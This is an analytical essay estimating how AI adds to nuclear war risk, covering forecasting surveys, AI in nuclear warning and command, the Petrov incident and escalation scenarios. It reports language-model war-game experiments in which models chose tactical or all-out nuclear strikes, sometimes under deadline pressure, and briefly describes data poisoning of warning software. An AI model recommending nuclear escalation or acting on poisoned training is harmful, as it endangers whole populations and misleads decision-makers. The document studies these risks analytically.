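In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 forecasters debated in teams and tried to persuade each other. The tournament used the same threshold as LEAP, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, but its question was specifically about nuclear weapons. The median superforecaster put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, and the median among 13 nuclear experts was 8%. The forecasters named the effect of transformative AI on nuclear risk as one of their uncertainties, so their totals may include an allowance for AI of unknown size.

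Comparing the XPT with the 2024 survey gives some idea of how noisy these estimates are. The XPT superforecasters put the risk by 2050 at 1.8%, or about 0.065% a year. The 2024 superforecasters gave a 1% risk by 2045, or about 0.048% a year, even though they were asked about a death toll some 80 times smaller, which must be at least as likely to be reached. The groups were not identical, and the XPT began a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, when nuclear war may have been more on people's minds. But a difference of less than a factor of two between two such surveys is probably not worth explaining.

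Williams and colleagues also list surveys from before the recent advances in AI. In 1997, the median estimate among 11 nuclear experts was a 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047. In 2005, Senator Richard Lugar surveyed 79 specialists in non-proliferation and national security, and their median estimate was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack came, but this is weak evidence against their estimate. Even if the yearly risk it implied had continued until 2026, there would have been about a 63% chance of no attack in those 21 years. These older figures also can't be compared directly with the newer ones, because they count even a single nuclear attack, while the newer ones require 10 million deaths.

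*Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reports forecasts of whether the United States and China would make neural networks an essential part of their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) by 2028. The forecasters had excellent records on the prediction platform Metaculus. Their median probability was 20% for the United States and 15% for China. Processing noisy signals, planning missile trajectories and choosing targets all counted as NC3 uses, but wargames did not.

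These figures look low because the forecasters were estimating the chance of both adoption and credible public evidence of it by 2038. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that the United States would adopt the technology and a 35% chance that the public would then find out, which gives 21%. For China, the same forecaster's estimates were 70% and 15%, which gives about 11%. The forecasters thought China was more likely than the United States to adopt neural networks, since it had made AI a priority and had fewer old systems to replace. An estimate of the probability that AI is present in a country's NC3 should therefore be considerably higher than the headline figures. The forecasts also do not cover whether AI, once installed, would make a war more or less likely.

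### From 2045 to 2100

The 2024 survey stops at 2045, while the AI share concerns the whole century. The simplest way to bridge the gap is to assume that the yearly risk stays constant. There were about 21 years between the survey and 2045, and there are 74 years between 2026 and 2100. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over the longer period is the chance of avoiding it over the shorter one, raised to the power of 74/21:

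**risk by 2100 = 1 − (1 − risk by 2045)^(74/21)**

For the median expert, this is 1 − 0.95^3.52, or about 17%. Multiplying 5% by 3.52 would give nearly 18%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts some futures with two catastrophes.

| Forecast from the 2024 survey | By 2045 | Yearly risk | By 2100 at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 25th percentile | 1% | 0.05% | 3.5% |
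| Experts, median | 5% | 0.24% | 17% |
| Experts, 75th percentile | 18.5% | 0.97% | 51% |
| Superforecasters, 25th percentile | 0.15% | 0.007% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters, median | 1% | 0.05% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters, 75th percentile | 2.3% | 0.11% | 8% |

The XPT offers a way to check the assumption, because its participants gave forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The yearly risk implied for each period is:

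| Period | Nuclear experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to 2030 | 0.12% | 0.06% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.12% | 0.07% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.10% | 0.04% |

The rate hardly changes before 2050 and then falls, by about a fifth for the experts and a third for the superforecasters. Extending their 2050 forecasts at a constant rate would give 9% and 5% for 2100, but they forecast 8% and 4%. If the participants in the 2024 survey expected a similar decline after 2050, their medians for 2100 would be about 14% and just under 3%, instead of the 17% and 3.5% that a constant rate gives.

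Uncertainty about the level of risk is another reason to expect a constant rate to overshoot. Suppose an expert's 5% is the average of two equally likely possibilities, a world with a 10% risk of nuclear war by 2045 and a world with no risk. Reaching 2045 without a nuclear war would then be evidence for the world with no risk. The expert should therefore put the risk by 2100 at 15.5%, one percentage point below the constant-rate estimate.

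Both corrections are small compared with the disagreement between experts and superforecasters. A more serious worry is that AI might make the yearly risk much higher in some decades than in others. The forecasts for 2045 include the effect participants expected AI to have by then, and the conversion extends that average effect to 2100. The totals in the table could therefore be too low if AI's largest effects come after 2045, or too high if AI causes a dangerous period that ends before then. The XPT forecasts cannot resolve this, because participants left the effect of transformative AI open.

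### Using the forecasts in an estimate

Both medians for the total risk of nuclear catastrophe before 2100 fall between about 3% and 17%, with or without the correction for a falling rate. However, a quarter of the experts gave forecasts that imply a risk above 50%.

This disagreement about the total matters less for estimating AI's share of the risk than for estimating the amount of risk from AI. If AI accounts for a tenth of the total, that is 1.7 percentage points using the experts' median and about a third of a point using the superforecasters'. Forecasters can therefore make progress on the share while quite unsure about the total, although at very high totals AI would more often only hasten a war that would have happened anyway.

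The only answer in these surveys that comes close to estimating AI's causal effect is the 7% to 20% for the NC3 policy. That range is more likely too high than too low as a measure of the risk that further AI progress adds through NC3 errors, because the experts rated every policy generously and the superforecasters think inadvertent war is rare. For AI's effects on submarines, launch postures and the chance of a great-power war, the surveys offer at most a hint about how much each change would matter. Estimating how likely AI is to cause those changes requires evidence about the technology and how states behave.

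## AI in nuclear warning, command and control

The median expert in the 2024 survey thought a moratorium on high-risk AI in NC3 would cut the risk of catastrophe by a fifth, but respondents had to guess which uses it would cover. After a Washington roundtable of more than 60 specialists in February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) sorted the possible uses into eight groups, from simulating how warheads age to advising a president. The participants thought research uses might be fairly safe, but that support for decision-makers could carry extreme risks.

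### What AI does in NC3

Nearly all the public evidence about AI in sensing an attack, assessing it, advising the leader and transmitting orders is American.

AI is closest to routine use in sensing. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American warning systems as semi-automated, with software detecting and tracking possible missiles and human operators interpreting the results. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false tracks. It would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether the object was a missile. Agahi also proposes that AI could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect readings that point to a broken sensor.

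The best guide to what the Pentagon wants for assessment is *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request to companies from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military. The request closed in September 2026. The software would merge radar data, satellite images, live video and classified reports into one picture of space and missile threats within five seconds of the data arriving. It would attach confidence scores to its alerts and send results to both people and automated command-and-control software. The request does not mention nuclear weapons, but the United States uses the same satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear missiles, so software of this kind will very likely feed into nuclear warning at some point.

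No government has confirmed that AI advises its leaders on nuclear use. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the 2026 war with Iran, but they think nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat". Most evidence about AI as a crisis adviser comes from war games with language models.

As for transmitting orders, Scharre and Depp say that the Pentagon is bringing AI into the cybersecurity of NC3. Software that reroutes messages around damaged links is on the Federation of American Scientists' list of possible uses. So is AI with the authority to launch, which no state says it has or wants. (The automatic retaliation systems of the Cold War did not depend on AI.)

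Much less is public about the other eight nuclear states. The 2022 forecasts rated China more likely than the United States to adopt neural networks. France and the United Kingdom have complained that a UN resolution ignored AI's benefits for NC3, which suggests that they want to keep the option of using it. For Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, statements about AI in NC3 are mostly conjecture.

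### How often an alarm would be real

Suppose that the probability of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, that a warning system detects 99% of attacks, and that it raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. (All three numbers are invented.) Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, we should expect one attack and 100 false alarms. An alarm therefore means a real attack only about 1% of the time:

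**P(attack given an alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098**

Each row of this table changes the example in one respect, except the last, which modifies the row above it.

| Situation | Chance that an alarm means a real attack |
|---|---|
| Original example | 1% |
| The system detects every attack | 1% |
| False alarms occur on one day in 100,000 | 9% |
| A crisis raises the daily probability of attack to one in 1,000 | 91% |
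| A second, independent sensor with the same error rates agrees | 99% |
| The second sensor agrees, but shares 1% of the first one's false alarms | 49% |

Reducing false alarms makes a large difference, while improving detection makes almost none. The most valuable safeguard is a second sensor that fails for different reasons from the first, which is why Russia and the United States want two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack.

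AI could weaken that safeguard without anyone noticing. If one program interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a single flaw can produce the same mistake about both. The officers on duty would see two sensors in agreement and might treat the alarm as 99% reliable when the true figure was closer to 49%. Designers can avoid this by keeping the two analyses separate, but the new software is attractive because it merges them.

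In the crisis row, the equipment is no worse than before and an officer who believes the alarm is reasoning correctly, but about one such alarm in 11 would still be false. A system's record in quiet years is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous its errors would be in a month when leaders already expect an attack.

### The Petrov incident

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Tensions were high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks earlier. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that Petrov risked not alerting his superiors; in other accounts he reported a malfunction to them. No missiles arrived, and the satellites had apparently mistaken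 sunlight on high clouds for the heat of rocket motors.

Petrov later gave several reasons for his doubts. He expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Suppose one in 20 real attacks would start with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few. Seeing only five missiles would then be enough to cut the odds of a real attack tenfold, from the 1% in the example above to about 0.1%.

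People often cite Petrov to show that a human must stay in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the decision. That is a reasonable lesson, but the incident is a less clear guide to modern AI, because the Soviet computer did not learn from data. A system trained on enough pictures of sunlit clouds might never have raised the alarm. But its developers would have needed to know that sunlit clouds were a problem, and the Soviet designers apparently did not. A learning system can fail in situations its developers left out of its training data.

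Petrov also had good reason to distrust his equipment. His successors may not, and they would find it much harder to overrule a system that had worked perfectly for 20 years.

We can't infer from Petrov's good judgement what most officers would have done. If he had reported an attack, his commanders and the Soviet leadership would still have had to believe the report and decide to fire. The incident is good evidence that warning systems can fail in ways their designers did not expect, but weak evidence about how often such a failure would lead to war, with or without AI.

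### Scarce data and too much trust

There has never been a nuclear missile attack for AI systems to learn from, so developers have to use test launches, space launches and simulations. Analysts at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warn that a system could do well in simulations and still struggle in real operations, because there is so little data from nuclear command, control and communications for training it or measuring its accuracy.

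Measuring accuracy would be slow even with a perfect test site. To be 95% confident that false alarms occur on fewer than one day in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 days (82 years) in a row without one. They could save time by replaying old sensor recordings, but those would not include an enemy's newest missiles or decoys. Participants in the Washington roundtable described current AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so success on one kind of alarm may not carry over to another. Several participants wanted to test the operators and the software together.

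Testing them together matters because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over other evidence or one's own judgement. Suppose that new software cuts false alarms to a tenth of their former number. Operators come to trust it, and where they used to believe one false alarm in 50, they now believe one in four. The number of false alarms they believe goes up by a quarter, even though the software is ten times better. (These numbers are invented too, and a smaller increase in trust would leave everyone safer.)

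An incident from the war with Iran suggests that this worry is more than theoretical. In the spring of 2026, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and its writers had used AI to produce it. The military began to plan a response, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) adds that officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation.

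This happened outside NC3, and the account relies on unnamed sources. It is partly reassuring that people caught the error, but they caught it late, after it had passed through an organisation with many people whose job was to check it. A president deciding whether to launch on warning might have less than ten minutes.

### Cyberattack

An enemy could also deliberately make warning software fail. The RSIS analysts describe data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts corrupted examples into a system's training data, for instance to make it ignore a certain threat. The flaw might stay hidden until a crisis. The SIPRI paper by Chernavskikh and Palayer, which deals mainly with non-nuclear forces, adds that attackers could extract secrets from an AI model or disable it at a critical moment.

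A state planning a first strike would want to hide its missiles from the victim's sensors. It would have little reason to make those sensors show missiles that do not exist, since that might provoke a launch against itself. A terrorist group, or a third country that wanted two rivals to fight, might have such a reason. Faked attacks therefore seem less likely than attempts to blind sensors, but they would lead more directly to inadvertent war.

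Even an intrusion that does no damage can be dangerous. A government that finds foreign software in its warning network cannot easily tell whether the intruder was spying or preparing to disable the network before a strike. In a crisis, it might assume that a strike was coming.

AI is making capable attackers more common. By late 2026, the strongest models could break into hardened test networks without human help, although the tests included no active defenders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* also cites evidence, published by the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, that states and other groups had tried to use advanced AI in cyber operations.

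None of this is evidence that anyone has breached an NC3 system. Designers isolate these networks and keep their details secret, so an attack would be hard to carry out and even harder to rehearse. That protection could weaken if the United States follows proposals to include commercial systems in its future NC3. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. It is unclear which side will gain more, but I suspect attackers will for as long as military software takes years to approve, because finding a flaw is of little use to a defender who cannot fix it quickly.

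### Promises of human control

On 16 November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had made a broader promise to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions.

If AI misread a radar signal and a president launched in response, a human would still have made the decision, so this use of AI would be compatible with the Biden–Xi statement. The 2022 promise arguably covers warning as well, since warning informs the decision, but "involvement" could mean as little as an officer glancing at a screen.

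Chernavskikh and Palayer found in mid-2025 that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states, which must mean five, had explicitly promised human control. The fifth appears to be Pakistan, which endorsed similar language at a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. That would leave Russia, India, Israel and North Korea without such a promise.

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) went further, demanding human control and oversight over all of NC3 and urging nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but it is not binding and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and the other six voted against. According to the RSIS analysts, Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first, while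 France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text left out AI's benefits. Pakistan wanted it to cover risks beyond NC3.

Three of the states that voted against the resolution had already promised not to let machines launch their nuclear weapons, so a vote against it does not show that a state wants this. The opposition does suggest that nuclear states do not want others to set rules for their NC3. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons repeated the call for human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*).

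These promises rule out something that no government has said it wants, and do not address most of the failures described above. They include no standard for testing warning software, no minimum time for a human to think, and no way for other countries to check compliance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that human control means much if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or have so little time that they need AI to keep up. In the 2024 survey, the median expert would not have changed their forecast of catastrophe if they learned that every declared nuclear state had promised human control.

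States can adopt more practical measures without waiting for their rivals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends fail-safe reviews, regular independent checks for ways that a weapon could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. The Federation of American Scientists suggests "firebreaks" to prevent software introduced for maintenance or routine monitoring from being used for warning or decision-making without a new review.

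### How much risk this adds

Added risk is the fraction by which a channel raises the yearly rate of nuclear catastrophe above what it would be without further AI progress. Nobody has measured it for NC3, so the figures below are judgements. They come from multiplying two numbers: the share of nuclear risk that comes from inadvertent war, and the proportion by which AI errors and AI-assisted cyberattacks would raise the risk of such a war.

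| Case | Share of risk from inadvertent war | Increase in inadvertent war due to AI | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Central | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| High | 50% | 40% | 20% |

The first column is an inference from the 2024 survey. The superforecasters weighted deliberate over inadvertent use by 11 to 1, which implies an inadvertent share of about 8%, and the experts weighted them equally, which implies 50%. The central figure is the geometric mean of the two shares.

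The second column is an illustrative assumption. In the central case, AI causes one extra inadvertent war for every five that would have happened anyway. A much higher figure seems hard to defend while the Pentagon gives nuclear AI a low priority, people still interpret the warnings, and states such as Pakistan store their warheads apart from their launchers. A figure near zero would require militaries to avoid all of the following in systems they cannot fully test: errors shared between sensors, excessive trust in AI, and new cyber weaknesses. The high case would require several states to rush into using AI to assess attacks.

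If AI in NC3 added 20% to the risk, it would account for about 17% of the total. The median expert's answer about the moratorium is close to that and probably too high, so the high case is near the top of the plausible range.

The figures include only the wars that AI would cause. They leave out the benefit of better software preventing false alarms, which is estimated separately, so even the low case is above zero.

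The added risk should start close to zero, because the baseline includes errors by AI of the 2026 standard. It could reach the levels in the table from about 2030, as the United States modernises its NC3 and other states do the same on unpublished timetables. It would then last as long as nuclear states remain ready to launch on warning. If they gave up that option, most of the added risk would disappear, because a leader who waited would learn that an alarm was false when no warheads landed.

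## Escalation at machine speed and AI advice in a crisis

A nuclear war could also begin with every warning system working properly, if two nuclear-armed states were fighting a conventional war and one decided to use a nuclear weapon. AI outside the nuclear forces could make that decision more likely by speeding up the fighting, directing strikes at equipment with a nuclear role, or giving leaders bad advice.

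### A clash over Taiwan

Suppose China blockades Taiwan in 2033 and the United States sends warships to escort merchant vessels through. The Chinese navy has programmed its armed drones to approach any ship that enters the blockade zone, and the US Navy has programmed its own drones to shoot down anything that approaches. Each rule is sensible by itself, but together they could within seconds start a battle that neither government wanted. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) warned that the overall result could be harmful if both sides used automation to react at "machine speed".

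The two governments could still stop there. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar moment on 214 national security experts. In 48 teams, they advised an American president during a crisis near the Taiwan Strait, in which a new AI weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. Their advice after the accident depended on whether China then tried to escalate, so the accident did not automatically lead to war. But the rules they recommended before the accident for using the weapon did not measurably differ between teams told its accuracy was high and teams told it was low.

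If the fighting spread, AI would help both sides find targets faster. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), the strategist Peter Singer (not the philosopher) writes that US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the war with Iran, using AI to track and sort them. That is about 360 a day. *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, by Nazir and Imtiaz, reports that an Indian officer claimed 94% accuracy for an AI targeting system that India used against Pakistan in May 2025. It is unclear what that figure measured, but a 6% error rate at the American pace would mean about 21 mistaken strikes a day.

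Even a correctly aimed strike could hit something with a nuclear role. Conventional and nuclear forces are called entangled when they share launchers, satellites or command networks. About a third of China's 300 medium-distance missile launchers are nuclear. The United States would want to destroy the conventional ones, which threaten its ships and bases. If American forces could not tell the two kinds apart and struck ten launchers at random, they would have a 98% chance of hitting at least one nuclear launcher. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, so that launcher might well carry no warhead, but China's leaders could still conclude that the United States had begun to destroy their nuclear deterrent.

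China could face the same confusion about US forces. Chernavskikh and Palayer's SIPRI paper notes that the United States uses nuclear-capable stealth bombers for conventional attacks on ships. Chinese officers who saw such bombers approaching would not know whether they carried nuclear or conventional weapons.

The United States would hunt Chinese launchers with or without AI, and would hit some nuclear ones by mistake. AI would increase the number of these mistakes, since software that finds more launchers each day also finds more nuclear ones.

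The record so far is moderately reassuring. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify a nuclear response, but Russia has not used nuclear weapons. Neither did Pakistan when India struck bases with suspected nuclear missions. These cases show that a strike on entangled forces does not automatically lead to nuclear use. They are weaker evidence about a war between the United States and China, which might involve hundreds of such strikes.

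### Whether fast combat forces fast nuclear decisions

Drones may have to fire within seconds, but a leader in a conventional war can usually take days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Singer explains that the pressure for speed does not simply carry over to nuclear weapons because armies want AI to find, hit and recheck thousands of moving targets, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners chose long ago. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military to suppliers, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

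Faster combat forces leaders to decide sooner whether to use nuclear weapons when it destroys their means of retaliation or the sensors that would detect an attack. A leader who is losing launchers every hour can't wait a week to find out what the enemy intends. The danger is greatest for states that can launch within minutes and least for those that store their warheads apart from their delivery systems.

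The number of people who must agree to a launch also matters. In Russia and France, as in the United States, one leader can order it. The SIPRI paper suggests that China may require approval from a collective body, but Singer writes that the authority rests solely with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi Jinping.

A quick conventional defeat could also lead to nuclear use, though over days or weeks. Horowitz and colleagues argue that swarms of autonomous weapons could give one side so large an advantage that a nuclear-armed opponent would threaten or use nuclear weapons to avoid losing. They quote Russian strategists who expect robotic systems to "yield results comparable to the battlefield efficiency of nuclear weapons". If AI shortened a war from a year to a month, diplomats would have less time to end it before one side became desperate. Because countries can also lose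 wars without AI, this effect adds to nuclear risk only if AI makes defeats more sudden or makes nuclear-armed states suffer them more often.

Singer's example of lost decision time is the hypersonic glide weapon, which is launched by a rocket and then manoeuvres towards its target. Singer says AI-enabled guidance made these weapons possible, and estimates that they cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. This estimate probably overstates what further AI progress would do. Infrared satellites can detect the rocket that launches a glider much as they detect any other, although radar would pick up the glider later and its target would be harder to predict. Russia, China and the United States have already developed these weapons, so most of their effect is already part of the baseline.

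### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how readily they escalate. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight copies of the same model each ran a country for 14 simulated days. They tested five models in three scenarios, ten times each. Nuclear attacks made up about 7% of the actions of GPT-4-Base, which had not been through safety training and once explained a nuclear strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it." For the four models that had been through safety training, the figure was at most 0.21%.

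The best-known experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), came from King's College London in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

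At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which the models did in about 7% of their moves. When one side took a nuclear step, including threats, the other backed down 25% of the time.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring only three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, but the simulation replaced both choices with all-out war. It sometimes substituted a more extreme action for a model's choice to represent accidents and unauthorized acts.

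GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, and its win rate rose from zero to 75% when there was a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. If the deadline explains even part of the change, a model that seems cautious in ordinary testing could give much more aggressive advice to a government that is running out of time.

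The *New York Post* called the models "bloodthirsty", and Nazir and Imtiaz went too far when they wrote that the experiment proved that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons that has held since 1945. The rules of the game rewarded escalation. Whichever side took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. Nuclear combat also wore down both sides' forces, but a model that was playing to win had good reason to use nuclear weapons and, unlike a real leader, would not have to live in the country that was left.

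Leo Keay, a researcher who builds on Payne's work, thinks such abstract games offer little insight into real escalation. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the London defence think tank RUSI, Keay describes more realistic simulations, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Keay gave a language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from earlier war games, then ran the scenarios hundreds of times. States tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the regional war, well before their survival was in doubt. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and most wars ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining.

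Keay reached similar conclusions in exercises with human players. That agreement is only modest support, since the model had already received lessons from war games. If the pattern is right, it gives more reason to worry about sudden conventional defeats than about machines that rush into all-out war.

The largest test points to more restraint than Payne's games do. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy. In the questions about a crisis or war, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Threatening to use them was more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. On average, the models recommended either threats or use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% of the time when advising the United States.

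*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested models in a board game in which a nuclear strike always won and the victim could not retaliate. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched a strike in 40% of runs prompted in English and in none of those prompted in Japanese.

All three 2026 experiments tested GPT-5.2, so comparing them can show how much the set-up matters for a single model.

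| Experiment | Task | How often GPT-5.2 chose to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, open-ended | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country that must win by a set turn | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Choose the last move against a rival that can't retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

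These rates count different things (one game contains many decisions), but the range is still too wide to call GPT-5.2 either safe or dangerous in a nuclear crisis. A government would learn more by testing the exact system it planned to use, with the instructions and documents its staff would give it.

### From simulated advice to real leaders

A language model's choices in a game are poor evidence about what a president would do. The experiment by Lamparth and colleagues allows the most direct comparison, because three older OpenAI models played the same game as the 214 experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions at rates similar to the experts', GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9, so the more capable models were not more like the experts by this measure. The models were more aggressive than the experts in some ways, but all three were also more inclined to hold fire unless fired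 upon.

The models were especially bad at representing different kinds of people. It made no significant difference whether Lamparth and colleagues described the players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A simulation with that flaw can't show how a crisis would change under a different leader. Lamparth and colleagues' game also had no nuclear options, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. The SIPRI paper cites Rivera and colleagues as finding that models often escalate more than human participants, but their experiment had none. It is therefore still unknown whether AI advisers would recommend nuclear use more often than human ones.

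Simulations are better evidence about the advice itself. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times and got the same answer each time for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Two officers could put the same question to the same software and bring the president conflicting recommendations. An official who already wanted to threaten nuclear use could keep asking until the software recommended it.

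Singer doubts that any of this would matter much, because leaders are too sure of their own judgement to hand over the most important decision of their lives. This is persuasive about launch orders but less so about what shapes a leader's view beforehand, since Singer also thinks AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war by fuelling an arms race, spreading false information and making rivals' strength harder to judge. A leader who would never ask a chatbot whether to launch might still read a briefing in which AI had estimated the enemy's intentions. Software that is good at physical predictions, such as where a missile will land, can still misjudge the enemy's resolve.

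False information can also reach leaders from outside. During the fighting in May 2025, an AI-generated recording of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated online. Nothing suggests it changed either government's decisions, but Singer notes that American and Pakistani leaders have both reacted to AI-generated images on other occasions.

Training may help people judge AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) finds people at the US Military Academy less prone to automation bias than the general public and more realistic about what AI can do. Presidents and prime ministers, who would make the final decision, do not usually have that training.

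### The added risk of escalation

The added risk is again the share of nuclear risk that comes from deliberate use, multiplied by the proportion by which AI would raise that part of the risk. Deliberate use includes leaders using nuclear weapons to avoid losing a conventional war. Surprise attacks in peacetime are probably rare enough to ignore. The central estimate for warning errors put inadvertent war at 20% of the risk, which leaves 80% for deliberate use. All three cases use 80% because the increase due to AI is much more uncertain than this share.

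| Case | Share of risk from deliberate use | Increase due to AI | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Central | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| High | 80% | 20% | 16% |

The increases are illustrative assumptions. In the central case, for every 20 conventional conflicts that would have turned nuclear anyway, AI causes one more to do so. To justify an estimate near zero, one would have to assume that faster targeting hits hardly any additional nuclear forces and that AI has almost no influence on what leaders believe. But a figure far above 5% is hard to reconcile with the restraint of Russia and Pakistan, or with the fact that leaders would usually have days to think. The high case would require rival powers to let large autonomous forces open fire without approval, close to entangled missile units, while their leaders relied heavily on AI assessments.

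The 2024 survey provides a rough check. On learning that nuclear and conventional systems had become more intertwined, the median expert would raise their forecast by 10%, while the median superforecaster would not raise theirs. AI would be only one cause of that intertwining, so a central figure of 4% seems reasonable.

These figures include wars that autonomous weapons start by accident. They exclude wars over shifts in power and planned attempts to disarm a rival, which need separate estimates. They also exclude any benefit from AI that helps leaders see a way out of a crisis.

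The added risk is close to zero today, because AI targeting like that used against Iran is already counted in the baseline. It could reach the levels in the table in the early 2030s if the major powers field large autonomous forces by then. Singer argues that arms races are most dangerous early on, when leaders do not yet understand the new weapons. If so, the added risk would be highest in the first decade or so, then decline as commanders gained experience. It would probably persist as long as nuclear-armed rivals still prepared to fight each other with conventional weapons.

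## AI-enabled threats to retaliatory forces

The wars considered so far begin with a mistake or with conventional fighting that escalates. A nuclear war could also begin because one state thinks it can disarm another through some mix of counterforce strikes, attacks on command networks and missile defence.

No state today can eliminate the ability of Russia, China or the United States to retaliate with nuclear weapons. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a country with a large lead in AI might be able to by the mid-2030s. Several specialists in nuclear forces disagree, largely because of submarines.

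### Finding a submarine

Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar picks up a submarine's own noise, while active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo. Passive sonar seems to be becoming less effective as submarines get quieter. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they occasionally collide with each other.

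American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russian and Chinese boats are easier to hear, so they mostly stay in "bastions", waters near home that their ships, aircraft and mines can protect. The United States was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the boats were noisy and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open Atlantic.

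AI already helps navies listen for submarines. In July 2026 the US Navy tested SensorMAX, software from the defence contractor Lockheed Martin that analyses the sounds picked up by floating sensors. Peck (2026) reports in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* that operators could retrain it on a new sound in under five minutes, and that a helicopter crew could monitor eight sensors at once, twice as many as before. These improvements help a crew that already knows roughly where to look much more than a navy that has to search an ocean.

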